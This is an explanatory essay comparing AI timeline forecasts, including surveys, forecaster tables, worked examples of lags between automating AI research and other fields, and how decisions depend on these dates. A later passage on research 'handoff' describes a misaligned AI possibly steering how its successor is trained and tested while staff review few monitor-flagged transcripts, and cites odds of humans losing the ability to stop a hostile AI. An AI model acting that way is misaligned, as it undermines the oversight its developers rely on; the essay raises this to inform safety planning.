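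The 2116 date also depends partly on the statistical method. Half the respondents gave the chance of automation within 10, 20 and 50 years, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers. A date 93 years away therefore depends, for these respondents, on how the curve continues beyond 50 years. The format of the question matters too. For all tasks, the median was 34 years away among people who gave probabilities for set years, but only 17 years away among those who gave years for set probabilities.

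The wording makes less difference to the early part of the forecast. Respondents gave a 10% chance of automating all tasks by 2027 and all occupations by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the median dates. These surveys are therefore more useful for preparing for an early arrival than for estimating a median date.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations into one estimate, partly because people have reported the date for tasks far more widely. Combining them prevents anyone from picking whichever date they prefer. But if some respondents were thinking about when AI will be able to do the work and others about when firms will use it, the combined date may not describe either event.

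### Where researchers placed AI research

The two-bin view usually puts AI research ahead of other fields. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey didn't seem to expect this. They estimated when the best-resourced AI companies would be able to build a system for each of 39 tasks within a year if they chose to. These were among the tasks they expected to take longest:

| Task | Years from 2023 |
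|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics | 27 |

Survey respondents thought AI would be able to wire a house two years before it could write a good paper about AI. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could do, the most common categories were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56) and management (49).

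These answers may be biased. AI researchers know what makes their own job difficult, but they may underestimate how much skill other jobs require. They had also just considered the automation of AI researchers, which could have brought similar jobs to mind. Some may have reasoned that people would still be working on AI until it could do everything else.

The respondents' forecasts for mathematics look much too late. The survey gave a Millennium Prize problem as an example of a long-standing problem, and OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, 24 years ahead of the forecast. Even if the proof turns out to be wrong, AI's recent mathematical work makes 2045 look very late for publishable theorems. This is a reason to distrust the order in which the respondents placed different kinds of work, as well as their dates.

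The 2024 survey doesn't fully solve this problem. Its authors think it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. A survey with more company researchers might therefore have given earlier dates.

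AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also asked 298 people to suppose that machines could already do every task, and to estimate the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. So even if typical respondents knew when machines would be able to do every task, they would still be very unsure when technology would start to advance much faster. The question did not cover the lag after AI takes over AI research.

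### Forecasters who date several milestones

Some forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, give separate dates for several events. In April 2025, the project's *AI 2027* scenario put automated coding in 2027. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, an update at the end of that year moved autonomous coding to the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

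The title of the group's November update says it "looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all". Mowshowitz disagrees and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows AI development.

New evidence about coding can move these dates quickly. In August, Lifland and colleagues explained that their original model relied on METR's time horizons, although nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extend that trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

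Suppose AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and an Automated Coder would make them nine times as fast. The speed multiplier minus one has to rise from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings. If each doubling takes six months, the Automated Coder arrives in two years.

Greenblatt's forecasts cover a wider range of events. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an online summary of his views, says that he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 30%. One reason was how well AI did on software tasks that are easy to check. In his Redwood Research post, he estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on these tasks than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be only about four times longer.

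The summary also gives Greenblatt's medians for later milestones and a date from Cotra. Both forecasters use the term "parity", which for Greenblatt means roughly that losing all the people would do less damage than going back to the AI of 2020. The summary gives the Automated Coder a higher probability than AI research parity of arriving by the end of 2028, but a later median. That is possible but odd, so the figures need some caution, and the table leaves out his median for the Automated Coder.

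Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, has separate questions about an easier and a harder form of general AI. Its July 2026 list of AGI questions shows median forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. According to the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), the harder question covers both cognitive and physical tasks.

The table adds Alexander's forecasts in Astral Codex Ten and two from Erdil:

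| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | At least an even chance in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Cotra | AI research reaches parity | Early 2030 |
| Cotra | AI research reaches supremacy, where removing people speeds it up | Within a year of parity |
| Greenblatt | AI research reaches parity | Early 2031 |
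| Greenblatt | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity across the technology and production behind AI, and in conflict | Late 2034 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including physical tasks | October 2032 |
| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Alexander | AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Even chance within ten years of the event above |
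| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

The two AI Futures Project forecasts come from different months, which is why the harder milestone seems to arrive first. Greenblatt expects only about a year and a half between parity in AI research and AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive work. This is close to the single-trajectory view for desk work, though he expects a somewhat longer delay before AI has the wider range of abilities in his last milestone. Erdil thinks there is a real chance of extremely capable AI within a few years, but his median forecast for full automation is more than a decade away.

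Metaculus forecasters have recently changed their forecasts much less than the AI Futures Project has. Their median for the harder question was 2062 in 2020, about 2042 in 2022 and 2032 by November 2024, and it was still 2032 in July 2026. *ETAI White Paper* predicts that robotics will lag behind cognitive work. If Metaculus forecasters agree, the physical part of the question may be why their date held steady while AI improved at coding. The July figure also predates METR's report on Anthropic.

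The conditions attached to a forecast can matter as much as its definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance.

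If one person held both of the expert forecasts, their chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%, so their overall median would be later than 2050. Comparisons with Alexander's 2034 or Metaculus's 2032 have to allow for the condition attached to the 2050 date and for its demanding definition of AGI.

Splitting the question doesn't always produce different dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 47% thought that AGI already existed or would within two years, and about 48% thought the same of AI that improves itself with little human help. These researchers may expect the two to arrive together. But 22% said that AGI already existed and 26% said the same of self-improving AI, so many of them probably had less demanding definitions in mind than those in the table.

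### Alexander's diffusion gap

Alexander gives a 25% chance that the diffusion gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. He doesn't give a 75% figure because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

He starts from personal computers, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, judging by AI companies' revenue growth, so he halves the figure to about 10 years. He expects regulation to cause most of any delay beyond three years, but notes that even Waymo's driverless cars have faced a regulatory delay of only about five years.

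The gap could also be much shorter. Companies needed specialists to install and protect computers, but AGI could do this work itself and train the staff.

The comparison with computers is loose because an accountant who gets a computer still does the job, whereas Alexander's diffusion gap ends only when AI does half of all knowledge-work jobs. Revenue also measures what customers spend on AI, not how many jobs they have handed over to it. His ten-year figure is better treated as a rough judgement than as an estimate from the history of computers.

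If the diffusion gap were independent of the AGI date, the median date for AI doing half of these jobs would probably be somewhat later than 2044, which is his AGI median of 2034 plus the median gap of ten years. The median of a sum usually isn't the sum of the medians, and his AGI forecast has a long tail of late dates. The diffusion gap could have one too.

### Adding a lag to a date

An invented example shows how to combine the two forecasts properly. Suppose AI research becomes fully automated in either 2028, with a probability of 60%, or 2036, with a probability of 40%. Another field then follows after a lag of either one year (40%) or 12 years (60%), and the lag doesn't depend on the date. Multiplying the probabilities gives four possible outcomes:

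| AI research | Lag | Other field | Probability | Probability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | 24% | 24% |
| 2036 | 1 year | 2037 | 16% | 40% |
| 2028 | 12 years | 2040 | 36% | 76% |
| 2036 | 12 years | 2048 | 24% | 100% |

The total passes 50% in 2040, so the median for the other field is 2040. If new evidence then raises the chance that AI takes over AI research in 2028 from 60% to 90%, the medians stay at 2028 for AI research and 2040 for the other field.

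Whether AI research becomes automated in 2028 or 2036, the other field can change before 2040 only if the lag is short, so the chance of change before 2040 remains 40%. The median stays at 2040 as long as the chance of the 2028 date is at least one in six.

If the evidence instead raises the chance of a one-year lag from 40% to 90%, the median moves to 2029, because the chance of both an early date and a short lag rises to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

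This comparison isn't quite fair, because one probability rose by 30 percentage points and the other by 50. Raising the chance of a short lag by only 30 points, to 70%, moves the median to 2037. The lag still has more effect than the date, but much less than in the original comparison.

Medians can also hide changes, especially when there are only a few possible outcomes. The average date for the other field is late 2038. It moves 2.4 years earlier if the chance of the 2028 date rises to 90%, and 5.5 years earlier if the chance of a short lag rises to that level. News about AI research therefore matters for other fields even when their median doesn't move.

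Subtracting one median from another can also give a misleading lag. When the chance of a short lag is 70%, the medians are 2028 for AI research and 2037 for the other field, but the lag in this example is never nine years. For the same reason, Metaculus forecasters may not expect a four-year lag, even though the two Metaculus dates are four years apart.

### When the date and the lag are linked

The date when AI research is automated and the lag before AI masters other fields may be related. Strong software-only feedback could bring that date forward and then produce AI that quickly masters other fields, in which case an early date would tend to come with a short lag. But an early date could also come with a long lag, because hospitals, regulators and robot makers would have had less time to prepare.

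The next table keeps the chance of the 2028 date at 60% and the chance of a short lag at 40%, but links them as strongly as possible in each direction:

| Date for the other field | Independent | Early date tends to bring a short lag | Early date tends to bring a long lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 24% | 40% | 0% |
| 2037 | 16% | 0% | 40% |
| 2040 | 36% | 20% | 60% |
| 2048 | 24% | 40% | 0% |

The median is 2040 in all three columns, but the risks are very different. If early dates tend to come with short lags, there is an 80% chance that the other field changes in either 2029 or 2048. If early dates tend to come with long lags, it changes in either 2037 or 2040, which makes planning much easier.

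The link between date and lag also determines how much news about AI research should affect forecasts for other fields. When an early date tends to bring a short lag, the chance of a short lag is two in three if AI takes over AI research in 2028 and zero if it does in 2036. Raising the chance of the 2028 date to 90% then makes 2029 the median for the other field, because the chance of a 2028 date followed by a short lag is 60% (0.9 × 2/3). If an early date brings a long lag instead, the median stays at 2040.

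Forecasters faced this question after METR's November report on Anthropic. Those who now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 have reason to bring forward their dates for medicine and law too if they think the acceleration comes from general improvements in how AI learns. They should move those dates much less if they think it comes mostly from better coding agents.

### Which date a decision needs

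Safety policy for AI companies depends mainly on the date for AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the process by which AI companies delegate their research to AI. Handoff is complete when people no longer direct, carry out, review or authorise any of the work. According to the paper, the companies expect this in 2027 or 2028.

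In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave about a 30% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, though it may miss that date.

Governments would need to prepare before full handoff in any case. Pistillo and colleagues worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI could influence how a company trains and tests the next model, and people would be less likely to notice if they had already left most of the checking to AI.

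People still set the overall direction of research and make the most important decisions, but they review very little of what AI agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want governments to track how much reviewing and decision-making companies hand over to AI, instead of watching only for the date when the handoff is complete.

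In the invented example, an official responsible for AI safety should plan for 2028, however long the lag in medicine is. The probability that AI takes over AI research that early doesn't have to be above 50%. If preparations cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage from a 2028 takeover of AI research, they are worth paying for at any probability above 10%. Mowshowitz argues that a plan should also work if the most important events don't happen in 2027.

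Waiting until AI has spread through the economy would be especially risky if people could lose control of it first. Alexander's rough guess is a 25% chance that, within three years of AGI, people would no longer have a plausible way to stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, and a 50% chance within ten years. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although they disagreed about when it might happen.

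A hospital needs to know when AI will be able and allowed to treat patients safely. The Forecasting Research Institute's date isn't suitable because its definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical, such as most nursing. Alexander's date for AGI isn't suitable either, because AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs without being able to examine a patient.

Suppose the invented example describes nursing, and AI takes over AI research in 2028. If a hospital immediately stopped training nurses, there would be a 60% chance that it had to wait until 2040 for AI to do their work. If it kept training them and AI was ready in 2029, it would have paid for some training it didn't need, which is probably a much smaller mistake. The hospital should focus mainly on evidence about the lag, such as clinical trial results, changes in regulation and the supply of capable robots. News from AI companies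 also matters if it shows that AI is learning physical or medical skills faster.

Someone choosing a career also needs to know how many working years they are likely to have before AI transforms the field. Suppose a student will finish training in 2031. The average number of years between then and the change in the field, counting zero if it has already happened, is:

| Forecast | Average years of work before the change |
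|---|---|
| Original example | 8.3 |
| 90% chance that AI takes over AI research in 2028 | 6.1 |
| 90% chance of a one-year lag | 3.4 |

These averages describe the time until AI transforms the field, but people may lose their jobs at a different time. AI often assists workers before it replaces them, and a career could still be a good one if AI helps with a fifth of the work. Portfolio reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%.

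The student also has to use the date for the field they plan to enter. If that field is AI research, there is no lag to add. In the original example, there is a 60% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research before they graduate, and otherwise they will have about five years to work in it.
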